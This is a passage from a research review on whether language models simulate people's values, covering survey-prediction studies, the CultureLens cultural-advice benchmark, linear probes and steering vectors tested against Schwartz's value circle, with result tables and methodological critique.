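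| Information in the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Details and an opinion from another factor | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Details and an opinion from the same factor | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

As predicted, an opinion from the same factor reduced the error for all four models, while an opinion from another factor barely changed the error or increased it.

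A model might get this result by repeating the answer it was given. To rule this out, Chuang and colleagues stated the same opinion in two opposite ways. For example, they stated that it is certainly true that states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths, and certainly false that they have more. ChatGPT's error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the opinions, instead of putting them in the prompt, produced a similar pattern for the two factors they tried.

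All the respondents were American, so national answer tables can't explain the result, but similar wording might explain much of it. The gain was largest for ghosts and other supernatural beliefs, where ChatGPT's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26. A statement about talking to the dead is obviously related to one about seeing ghosts. On the partisan factor, which connects gun control with climate change, the federal deficit and trade unions, ChatGPT's error fell only from 1.41 to 1.34 and GPT-4o mini's from 1.19 to 1.15.

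The demographic details included political leaning, but the partisan opinion added little for most models even when those details were removed. The gain on the partisan factor was then 0.07 for ChatGPT and 0.01 for GPT-4o mini, Mistral got slightly worse, and only Llama improved clearly. The effect was therefore weakest where a shared dimension would have been most useful. These models are small or old, and current ones may well connect opinions on gun control and trade unions better. Repeating the experiment with newer models and value items would be worthwhile, especially if it compared statements that share a factor but few words.

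### How much a written profile preserves

The sentences in Abels and colleagues' profiles correspond to ten fixed questions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model read a sample of a person's judgments and describe the values behind them in its own words. They then trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the same person's other judgments from this description. Because the profiles don't follow Schwartz's theory or the cultural map, the study tests whether a short description of someone's values helps predict their judgments, not whether a particular set of dimensions is correct.

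Sorensen and colleagues measured how useful the profile was by how much it reduced the second model's prediction error, counted as the penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. If the penalty is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with the original judgments and 0.92 with the profile, the profile preserves 0.08/0.10, or 80%, of the usable information. With profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the actual figure was above 70% on all four of their large datasets. These covered American political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments. (In the last of these, the "people" were individual values, rights and duties, each treated as a separate judge.)

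The original judgments always contained the most information, whereas Abels and colleagues found that descriptions work better than raw answers. This is probably because Gemma was trained to use raw judgments and Abels and colleagues' models were not. Turning answers into words necessarily loses information, but it can help a model that would otherwise misread the answers.

In most datasets that included demographic details, value profiles were more useful than those details for predicting answers. The exception was political opinion, where party and ideology predict a great deal. Combining profiles with demographic details generally worked best, so the demographics added some information that the profiles lacked.

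The researchers then assigned everyone to one of a few shared profiles. Two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information for toxicity and 51% for political opinions. With eight profiles, predictions were about as good as when each person had a separate one. The political groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method had no data on ideology. A few shared profiles preserved much less information for hate speech and moral judgments. The number of dimensions needed may therefore vary widely by subject.

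These tests involved new people but mostly familiar questions. In the political dataset, about 10,000 people answered the same 77 questions, so Gemma had learned from other people's answers to the questions it was tested on. The 70% figure shows how well a description can summarise a person, but gives little evidence of how well it would predict answers to new questions.

### How simple statistics compare

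Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) also used World Values Survey data in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, and they provide the kind of statistical comparison that Abels and colleagues lack. They turned the survey's answers into statements, gave a model up to 200 of one person's statements, and had it predict which position that person took on 39 other questions. They tested this on 800 people and repeated it with three different sets of questions. The table gives the results for simplified answers, grouped by their general direction.

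| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on survey answers | 74.7% |

Even with 200 answers, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that ignores the person and always picks the world's most common answer. Looking up people who had answered similarly worked much better, so the answers contained enough information to do better. The statistical methods had the advantage of using other people's answers to the target questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the comparison shows why improving on a country prompt isn't enough to establish that a model uses a profile well.

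Llama scored 54.3% before fine-tuning and overtook the similarity method after training on data from 1,600 people per question. The similarity method reached 70.4% when it was also limited to 1,600 people. Language models can therefore learn efficiently how one person's opinions are connected, even if they connect them poorly without training.

Jiang and colleagues also found a limited form of screening off. Adding demographic details to a person's answers did not significantly change GPT-4o's accuracy, but it helped the weaker GPT-4o mini. As with the raw answers in Abels and colleagues' experiment, a model that has trouble interpreting opinions seems to rely more on demographics.

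*Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) made a similar comparison using a 2020 American election survey. The study gave Gemma 3 12B up to 25 facts about each respondent, divided into demographic details, political attitudes, and moral and social values. Gemma then predicted the person's opinion on ten topics without any training on the survey. Its predictions were compared with those of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on other respondents' answers.

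When each method used its best combination of facts, Gemma and the forest predicted individuals about equally well, though the forest did slightly better on several topics. Gemma came closer to the overall distribution of opinion on six of the ten topics. This may be partly because the forest was used to pick the most likely answer for each person. If 60% of people with some background favour a policy, this approach predicts that all of them do. Averaging the forest's probabilities, as Abels and colleagues do with their models, might have reduced the gap.

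Attitudes and moral values usually helped Gemma more than demographic details did. On climate change, its score for individual predictions (1 is perfect) rose from 0.59 with three facts to 0.70 with all the political and moral ones. With demographic details alone, it fell far behind the forest on some topics, including gun regulation. These results support Abels and colleagues' preference for values over demographics, although some of the facts were political opinions close to the predicted topics.

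### Prediction without a theory of values

A model can also learn to predict answers to new questions without a description of people's values. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. For each question, the prompt named one of 22 groups, such as people in the South, and training moved the model's probabilities towards that group's actual distribution of answers.

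They then tested the models on Pew questions that were not in the training set and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which another organisation runs. The results for Llama 3 70B below are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the predicted distribution of answers into the real one.

| | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
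|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Repeated sampling of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning removed about two fifths of the excess error on the Pew questions and half of it on the General Social Survey. Abels and colleagues cite this study when they write that fine-tuned models generalise less well to unseen questions, but its results on that point are encouraging. The test questions were public, so the models might have been trained on some of the results. But the same models predicted answers much less accurately when prompted without fine-tuning, so earlier exposure to the results can't easily explain the improvement.

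The fine-tuned models also improved on groups they hadn't trained on. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed about 47% of the gap between the prompted model and the human limit for groups in the training data, and about 45% for age groups, which were not in it. That could happen if the model had only become better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues compared the predictions for each education group with the real answers of the others. Real people disagree more as the difference in their education grows. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two, while the original model did not.

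The model placed four new groups in roughly the right order between or beyond two known ones, as a model with an internal scale would. But that scale could represent education itself rather than a value, and the names of the groups already suggest their order. The study, which covers only American groups, shows that a model can learn to predict group differences on new questions without being given value dimensions, but not whether the model forms such dimensions during training.

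## Carrying a value profile over to other questionnaires and to behaviour

Abels and colleagues tested value profiles with ten profile items and 35 held-out items, all from the World Values Survey. The same organisation wrote the items, many share a scale, and much published research describes how answers to them are related. A model could therefore have predicted the held-out answers from what it had learned about this one survey.

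A harder test is whether a value profile from one source helps a model answer a questionnaire that other researchers wrote for a different purpose, or decide, without a list of options, what someone would do. Neither a habit of choosing high numbers on a ten-point scale nor a table of survey answers will help a model work out how an employee in Thailand should tell a colleague about mistakes.

Even if a value profile predicts a model's answers to other questionnaires, the model could still be partly recalling published results, because the results of those questionnaires are public too. For behaviour, a model's simulated people should show the same links to values as real people, at roughly the same strength. A perfect match between values and behaviour would count against the model, since people often act against their values or for unrelated reasons.

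### From the cultural map to moral foundations

Researchers gave models moral questionnaires well before they tried this kind of transfer. In 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire to GPT-3 and PaLM and compared the scores with those of human groups. They also found that prompts chosen to bring out a particular moral foundation changed a model's behaviour in a donation task. In 2025, Münker compared several models' scores with human scores from 19 cultural contexts and found that the models understated the moral differences between those contexts. Larger models were not consistently better. These studies showed how far models' foundation scores were from people's, but they did not show whether a model could derive foundation scores from values measured in another way.

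*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) started from the cultural map instead. It defined ten variables, such as religiosity, national pride and social trust, with two to four levels each, and combined the levels in all 93,312 possible ways. For each combination, the small open model gpt-oss-20B described a person, with a name, a job, a country and a sentence or two about how each variable shows in that person's life. The same model then answered the map's ten items and the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 as that person.

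Placing these people on the map was the easier task, because the ten variables cover nine of the map's ten indicators and so the descriptions more or less contained the answers. Even so, when Greco and colleagues repeated the work with two other models, the same combination often got a different position. The average distance was 1.4 map units between gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, and 1.8 between gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 8B.

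The moral questionnaire is the real test of whether a value profile carries over to another questionnaire. The table gives the average moral foundation scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for people at each level of a variable.

| Variable and foundation | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National pride and loyalty | 2.77 | 3.03 | 3.83 | 4.61 |
| Religiosity and purity | 2.55 | 2.69 | 4.09 | 4.21 |
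| Religiosity and authority | 3.53 | 3.59 | 4.30 | 4.42 |
| National pride and authority | 3.77 | 3.83 | 3.97 | 4.27 |

Every combination of the ten variables occurs once, so the variables are unrelated to each other among these invented people. The religious ones are no prouder of their country than the rest, so the gap in purity must come from religiosity itself or from whatever else the model added to their descriptions to match.

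Greco and colleagues found that the map's indicators correlate more strongly with loyalty, authority and purity (the binding foundations) than with care, equality and proportionality. If scores within each level are approximately normally distributed, the averages and quartiles they report imply correlations of roughly 0.84 between national pride and loyalty, 0.73 between religiosity and purity, and 0.40 between religiosity and authority.

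They had no human foundation scores to compare with these, but 0.84 is almost certainly too high. If a survey question on national pride had a reliability of 0.6 and a loyalty score had one of 0.85, the two could correlate at no more than √(0.6 × 0.85), or 0.71, even if pride and loyalty were the same thing. Part of the excess comes from the design, which puts a quarter of the people at each level of pride. Few real populations are so evenly divided, and a wide spread strengthens correlations. The rest looks like the excess coherence that simulated respondents show on other questionnaires.

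The link between pride and loyalty is also less impressive than it looks, because several of the MFQ-2's loyalty statements are about loyalty to one's country. The purity statements mostly concern chastity and the body, so the link between religiosity and purity depends less on similar wording. But purity doesn't rise steadily with religiosity. It rises by 1.66 points in total, 1.40 of them between "not very important" and "quite important". Greco and colleagues call such relationships approximately linear, but this one is closer to a single jump. The model seems to separate religious from non-religious people and respond little to degrees of religiosity, whereas a model with an internal scale should respond to each step.

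If the model first reduced each person to a position on the traditional–secular axis, all the indicators of that axis should affect a foundation related to it. Authority fits this fairly well. Its average score rises by 0.89 from the least to the most religious people, by 0.85 from those who want independence in children to those who want obedience and faith, and by 0.50 with national pride. The corresponding loadings on the map itself are 0.70, 0.61 and 0.60.

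Greco and colleagues searched 50 times for the set of variables that best predicted each moral foundation. Every time, the best set was religiosity alone for purity and national pride alone for loyalty. This suggests that, for these two foundations, the model relied on the most relevant sentence in the description rather than on an overall position. However, the search gave equal weight to every variable in a set, so it could have missed weaker influences.

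The conclusion that care, equality and proportionality are "culturally invariant" seems wrong, at least for equality. The average equality score rises from 1.81 among materialists to 2.76 among post-materialists, a bigger change than any single variable produces in authority. The conclusion relies partly on the share of people who score 4 or more, which never exceeds 5% for equality because the model gives almost everyone a low equality score.

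The experiment can't show whether country still matters once the value profile is given, because each description includes a country that the model chose to suit the values. It chose the United States for 17.5% of the people and Poland for 8.7%. Swapping the countries while keeping the rest of each description would show how much the country matters. It would also show whether the model links religiosity to purity in the same way everywhere. Atari and colleagues' human data suggest that this link should vary between countries.

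### From a dominant value to reported behaviour

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, did have human correlations to compare with. They used seven open models and ten prompts, each describing a person devoted to one of Schwartz's values. The prompt for power, for instance, describes someone who values status, prestige and control over people and resources. Each prompt is a much simpler profile than a full set of value scores.

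Each model answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's portraits and five other questionnaires 100 times under every prompt. To make the results resemble a human population, Yehudai and colleagues mixed the ten kinds of simulated person in proportion to how often each value dominates among people. About 53% of people have no dominant value, and the researchers used the model without any value prompt to represent them. They then correlated each value with each behaviour in the simulated population and scored how well the pattern matched published human correlations, with 1 being a perfect match.

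| Questionnaire | Average match, seven models | Source of the human correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it away | 0.78 | 46 Israeli business students |
| Frequency of everyday behaviours | 0.73 | Adults and students in four countries |
| Big Five personality traits | 0.64 | 246 Israeli psychology students |
| Willingness to donate to nine causes | 0.45 | 1,318 Australian and American donors |
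| Helping and sharing | 0.39 | 585 young Italians |

The models had some knowledge of which values go with which behaviours. No prompt named a country, so national answer tables can't explain the result, although published correlations between values and behaviour might have helped. Some prompts also resemble the questions. For example, the description of universalism mentions protecting the environment, and one of the nine causes is environmental organisations.

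The highest score in the table is the least reliable because the human pattern it is compared with comes from 46 students, and a correlation in a sample that small has a margin of error of about ±0.3. The low average for helping and sharing is partly due to one model, Llama 3 8B, which scored −0.04. The other six scored between 0.36 and 0.60.

These scores reflect the pattern of the correlations but not their strength, so the study doesn't show whether simulated people act on their values about as often as real people do. The models only answered questions about how often someone would have done something in the past year, or whether that person would give money away.

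Yehudai and colleagues also gave the models a completed value questionnaire, which is closer to an ordinary value profile, without the sentence describing the dominant value. The average match across models and questionnaires fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the questionnaire (0.68) as with the description (0.66), but Flan-T5-XXL, a much older model, fell from 0.62 to 0.18. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17, although the size of that drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives its score with descriptions as 0.68. Abels and colleagues similarly found that sentences work better than raw survey answers. Some models can apparently relate a stated value to behaviour but have trouble inferring the value from forty ratings.

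### Training on survey answers

In a prompted experiment, the description of the person's values stays in the model's context while it answers the other questions, so that text may be the only thing linking its answers. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the models through training.

Several open models first rated descriptions related to 20 values and were then fine-tuned to answer value-survey questions differently. Their answers also changed on survey questions left out of the training. Their behaviour shifted substantially on two tasks unlike a survey as well, judging moral situations taken from Reddit posts and choosing what to do in text-based adventure games.

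This is better evidence of a common cause behind survey answers and behaviour than any result from prompting, because nothing in a game specifies which values the model should express. The training must have altered something that the model uses both to answer surveys and to play games. That could be a value in Schwartz's sense or something much broader, such as a general tendency to play a kind or ruthless character. If the models had learned Schwartz's structure, training them to value power should reduce behaviour that expresses universalism, which is opposite power on Schwartz's circle, and have less effect on behaviour related to tradition or stimulation. Nie and colleagues studied the models' own values, so their experiment also doesn't show whether the same quantity produces a model's answers about Swedes and Nigerians.

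### Advice for 75 countries

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduced CultureLens, a benchmark on national differences in behaviour. It contains 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries, each based on a custom described in the Cultural Atlas, a public website that profiles national norms. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracted the customs and wrote the scenarios.

In one scenario, someone in Thailand has a colleague who presents a project plan with several errors. The documented custom is to avoid direct criticism, so the person should point out the errors indirectly. DeepSeek also labelled customs with up to three of Schwartz's nineteen values and wrote a sentence stating what matters. For the Thai custom, it chose interpersonal conformity and wrote that it is important to avoid harming or offending others.

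Arif and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The models chose between two actions in one format and gave advice in their own words in the other. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators about 86% of the time and were usually stricter when they differed. The table shows the percentage of matching answers for the 3,495 scenarios that had a value sentence.

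| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free advice** | | | |
| Value | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| Country | 62.9 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Country and value | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| **Choice of two actions** | | | |
| Value | 81.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

In free advice, adding the value to the country raised the score by 8.4 to 13.0 points, and adding the country to the value raised it by 11.6 to 17.0 points, so the country added information beyond the value. In the survey experiment by Abels and colleagues, by contrast, nationality added only modestly to a value profile.

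The format of the answers probably accounts for much of the difference. When the models chose between two actions, adding the country to the value changed the score by only 3.8 points for Llama, −0.6 for Gemma and 2.1 for Qwen. A survey item also lists its possible answers. If the choice is between criticising a colleague directly and doing it indirectly, knowing that it is important not to offend people is nearly enough to decide. Someone giving free advice has to think of the indirect approach first, and might instead suggest a private meeting or a compliment followed by frank criticism. Gemma and Qwen already scored above 93% with the value alone, so adding the country could not have raised their scores much, but Llama's score had more room to rise and still gained only 3.8 points.

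Customs also depend less on values than opinions do. In Indonesia, according to the Cultural Atlas, people do not open a gift as soon as they receive it. A host who opens a gift immediately and one who sets it aside may care equally about being polite, and only local convention determines which action is polite. DeepSeek assigned no value to this custom, and 62% of the scenarios have no value sentence. The part of a country's answer that the dimensions don't explain, u_cj in the earlier formula, is likely to be much larger for customs than for opinions about divorce or religion.

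When a prompt states a person's value, such as wanting to avoid giving offence, but doesn't name the country, the models seem to recommend what is customary in English-speaking countries. With no cultural information in the prompt, their free-form advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. The gap was still 20 to 22 points when the prompt stated the value, but fell to between 6 and 7 points when it also named the country.

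The country's contribution could also come from recall, since the Cultural Atlas is online and a model may have read its page on Thailand. But a good simulation should draw on knowledge of local conventions, whatever its source. Two people with identical values, one in Bangkok and one in Sydney, would still handle a colleague's mistakes differently, so a model that ignored the city would be wrong about at least one of them.

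### Value sentences written for each custom

The profile in a survey experiment is the same for every question, so the model has to work out which of a person's values matter for an item on the courts or on bribery. In CultureLens, the model can skip this step. DeepSeek read the custom before picking a relevant value and describing it, so its description can hint at the answer. A fixed profile of Thai values, taken from a survey, would probably help less. The values in CultureLens therefore had an advantage that no real profile would have, which makes their failure to screen off the country more striking than it looks in the table.

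Arif and colleagues checked whether the value sentences just repeated the customs. In 2,208 of the 3,495 scenarios, the two share no content words, yet adding the value to the country still raised the score by 11.1 points for Llama, 6.6 for Gemma and 9.4 for Qwen. With two or more shared words, the gains were 21.7, 12.7 and 17.1. So shared wording inflates the benefit but doesn't account for all of it. This check would miss value sentences that paraphrase a custom without repeating any of its words.

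The gain also varied by value. It was only 2 to 6 points for interpersonal conformity, which accounts for over a third of the scenarios, but 19 to 23 points for dominance. Arif and colleagues point out that models recommend politeness anyway, so telling them politeness matters changes little. A value profile therefore helps more when its values are further from the model's default, much as country prompting helps more for Jordan than for Britain.

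### Following whatever the prompt states

Another part of CultureLens raises a doubt about most of the prompting experiments described so far. Arif and colleagues paired the country in the prompt with a false custom, for example that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. Over all 9,261 scenarios, adding the false custom lowered the share of free-form advice that matched the real custom from 58.2% to 17.6% for Llama, from 63.2% to 16.2% for Gemma, and from 74.5% to 42.9% for Qwen. Llama and Gemma still gave the right advice in about a quarter of the scenarios they had got right with the country alone, and Qwen did so in about half.

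In a smaller sample, only 5% to 8% of answers were correct when the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs. Attributing it to hearsay raised this to 31% for Llama, 45% for Gemma and 86% for Qwen. Fine-tuning on examples that correct false customs raised the share of correct answers to between 85% and 93%, even for eight countries left out of the training. The tuned models were somewhat too sceptical, following true customs 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before.

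If models follow a sentence about a custom this readily, they may follow a sentence about a value for the same reason. When a simulated person shows more loyalty after the prompt mentions national pride, an internal dimension could be the cause, or the model could be doing what the prompt implies. The wrong-name test can separate a country's influence from a profile's, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations, because the model would follow the profile in either case.

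CultureLens could help if it were extended slightly. None of its eight kinds of prompt pairs a country with a value that its customs contradict. A new kind could, for example, pair Thailand with a sentence saying that frankness matters more than feelings. A model that simply defers to the sentence should recommend frank criticism of the colleague and leave its advice on gifts and weddings unchanged. If its advice on those subjects also shifted towards that of people who value frankness, the model would be drawing on more than the sentence says.

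## Value dimensions in the activations of models

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it used an internal value dimension or only followed the prompt. With an open model, they can look for the dimension directly in the activations, the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and answering.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and the list is often several thousand numbers long. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of the research below assumes that a concept such as loyalty corresponds roughly to a direction in this space, so that a point lies further along that direction when the text has more to do with loyalty.

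A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from the activations:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes training one probe per layer for each of six moral foundations, on sentences that express the foundation and on matched neutral sentences. Each probe's weights, scaled to a length of 1, give the foundation's direction at that layer.

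A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs. The simplest way to compute one is to average the activations for texts that express a value and subtract the average for comparison texts. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for texts that favour tradition and (1, 1) for comparison texts. The steering vector would be (3, 0). Adding half of it to an activation of (2, 5) would give (3.5, 5), which the model would use in the rest of its computation.

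The comparison texts determine what the direction means. A contrast with neutral sentences may pick up moral language in general, so *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts each moral foundation with the other foundations and with ordinary social norms. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found that GPT-4o's examples of "security" were full of words like "online" and "digital", so a probe could detect computing rather than the value. They had GPT-4o write pairs of texts with the same setting and opposite values, and the number of frequent words shared by the two opposing sets of texts rose from 3 out of 25 to 17.

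Evidence from activations comes in three grades. The weakest is that a probe can decode a value, which shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it. Stronger evidence is that the directions for several values are arranged as a theory predicts, with compatible values pointing the same way and conflicting ones pointing apart. The strongest evidence is an experiment in which changing the activations along one direction changes the answers as the theory predicts. Even this shows only that the direction can influence answers when researchers intervene on it, and the model may ordinarily produce the same answers through a different mechanism.

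### The Schwartz circle among value vectors

Jin and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the vectors for Schwartz's ten values in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Excluding hedonism, their figures average 0.48 for values in the same broad group, such as benevolence and universalism, 0.34 for values in neighbouring groups and 0.25 for values in opposite groups. Schwartz's theory predicts this order, but even the vectors for opposite values mostly point in similar directions. Jin and colleagues single out security and self-direction, which conflict in people but have a similarity of 0.51 in the model. They conclude that models don't replicate the human value system.

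Centring the vectors removes much of this conflict. The ten vectors share a component, perhaps because each separates approving of something from rejecting it. If we subtract the average vector from each, much as Schwartz subtracts a person's average rating, the similarity of security and self-direction falls from 0.51 to about 0.08. Conformity and self-direction go from −0.19 to −0.50, and power and universalism from 0.04 to −0.42. Security and self-direction no longer look alike, but they still lack the opposition expected under the theory.

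Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, carried out a larger test and did centre the vectors. They used 20 values, Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity, and about 26,000 questions. Each question came with one answer that expressed a value and another meant to be neutral. For each value they took 200 of these and built a vector with seven different methods. They then compared the cosine similarity of every pair of values with the similarity the circle implies:

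T = cos(k × 18°)

k is the number of steps between the two values, counted the shorter way around the circle, and each step is 18°, a twentieth of the circle. Achievement and dominance are one step apart, so their similarity should be cos 18°, or 0.95. It should be 0 (cos 90°) for achievement and societal security, which are five steps apart, and −1 for achievement and dependability, which are ten steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle. The equal steps are an added assumption, since Schwartz's theory specifies only the order of the values.

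Four of the methods build vectors from differences between activations. The other three adjust a vector until it makes the model choose the desired answers. The table gives the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the circle's.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built from activation differences** | | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
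| CAA (difference of averages) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| **Optimised on answers** | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| **Unmodified activations** | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Vectors built from activation differences resemble the circle, while vectors optimised on answers hardly do. This holds both for base models, which have only learned to continue text, and for instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that optimisation finds shortcuts, because any direction that flips the answer meets its objective. If so, a steering vector can change a model's answers without representing the model's values.

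The best result, 0.51, means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The reported probability of getting this by chance, less than one in ten trillion, is far too small, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent although they all come from 20 vectors. A better check would shuffle the values around the circle many times and count how often a random order fits as well as the true order. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, made a similar comparison with a text classifier, whose predictions became more coherent with the true order but not with a random one.

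The labels on the arguments are a bigger concern. Most of the data came from 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with the values each one expresses. These produced 25,517 examples, about 2.7 per argument. If people often give one argument two neighbouring labels, the same text contributes to both vectors and makes them similar, so the circle would partly reflect how people labelled the arguments. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half of the arguments had a single label. For Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 with CAA. It also fell for the unmodified activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so they attribute part of the drop to the different mix of examples. Repeating the analysis with no shared arguments would show how much of the circle remains. Paraphrasing every text made much less difference, so the circle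 probably doesn't come from particular words.

Within a model family, larger models came closer to the circle. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Gemma 3. But general ability isn't enough to ensure a close match, since Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41.

The same researchers ran a weaker check with the six moral foundations. Moral Foundations Theory doesn't arrange its foundations in a circle, so they could only test whether vectors within a family are more alike than vectors from different families. They put care and equality in one family and the other four foundations in the other. For the methods based on activation differences, average similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within families than between them. For the other methods, the difference ranged from −0.03 to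 0.03. The check used only fifteen pairs and a grouping that describes mostly Western samples, so it provides little evidence about the foundations themselves. It does suggest that the contrast between the two kinds of method isn't specific to Schwartz's values.

### Steering one value and watching the others

If the circle matters to how a model chooses its answers, steering the model towards one value should also affect the others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the models towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured how much more often the models chose answers expressing each of the other 19, which gives 380 effects. Some vectors raise every score and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and the average effect on each value. They then grouped the remaining effects by distance around the circle and scored how steadily the effects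 declined from neighbours to opposites, with 1 meaning a perfect decline.

For Qwen's base model, the methods based on activation differences scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the other methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. For Llama, they scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the other methods had negative scores. The paper describes this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the average effect is subtracted first, so both changes are relative to that average. If steering towards achievement raised dominance by 12 points and dependability by 4, and the average effect was 8, the adjusted effects would be +4 and −4, and dependability would count as suppressed even though it had risen.

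Weak steering doesn't explain the whole contrast between the methods. On Qwen, the two kinds of method raised the target value by similar amounts, 9 to 12 points and 6 to 10 points. On Llama, three of the methods based on activation differences raised it by 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the other kind. But the fourth, ODESteer, raised it by only 7 points and was still in the group that scored at least 0.43. Shared arguments could also inflate these results, if an argument used to build the vector for one value also appeared in the test for its neighbour.

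This is the best evidence so far that something like Schwartz's structure can affect a model's choices. It concerns the model's own default answers to questions on topics such as public policy, and the model was not asked what Swedes or Nigerians think.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about the structure in an earlier study, *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, answer questions about 17 values while playing 100 invented people. They also changed the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An algorithm then inferred a causal graph from the resulting 2,525 sets of scores by checking which correlations between values vanish when other values are held constant. An arrow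 from one value to another in this graph means that changing the first should change the second.

The models' own graphs predicted new results better than a reference graph did. When a value changed, the values downstream of it in the models' graphs also changed in 57% to 74% of cases, compared with 43% to 51% for the reference graph. But the predictions weren't precise, because values that should have stayed the same changed in 46% to 56% of cases.

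Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs significantly from that of humans, but their reference graph came from GPT-4o, which was told to use Schwartz's theory and common sense, rather than from human data. The 17 values include anxiety disorder, organization and positive coping, which have no place on Schwartz's circle, and the circle describes which values are compatible or in conflict, not which value causes which. The study instead shows that GPT-4o's graph of how values influence each other poorly predicts how these two models' answers change. Comparing the models with people would require the same analysis of human answers.

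### Directions for psychological scales

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) had human answers to compare with, from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires with 114 items. Their 16 subscales cover subjects such as empathy, mood, the Big Five traits and loneliness. The two closest to values measure how independent and how interdependent people consider themselves. The researchers tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned.

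To find the direction for a subscale, the researchers gave the model a completed set of all 114 answers. The answers for that subscale were at the maximum in one condition and at the minimum in the other, and the rest were random. The model then answered 20 open-ended questions, such as how the person spends a weekend, and the researchers subtracted the average activations in the low condition from those in the high condition. Because the other answers were random, overlapping examples can't make two subscales look alike, though they might in the study of the Schwartz circle.

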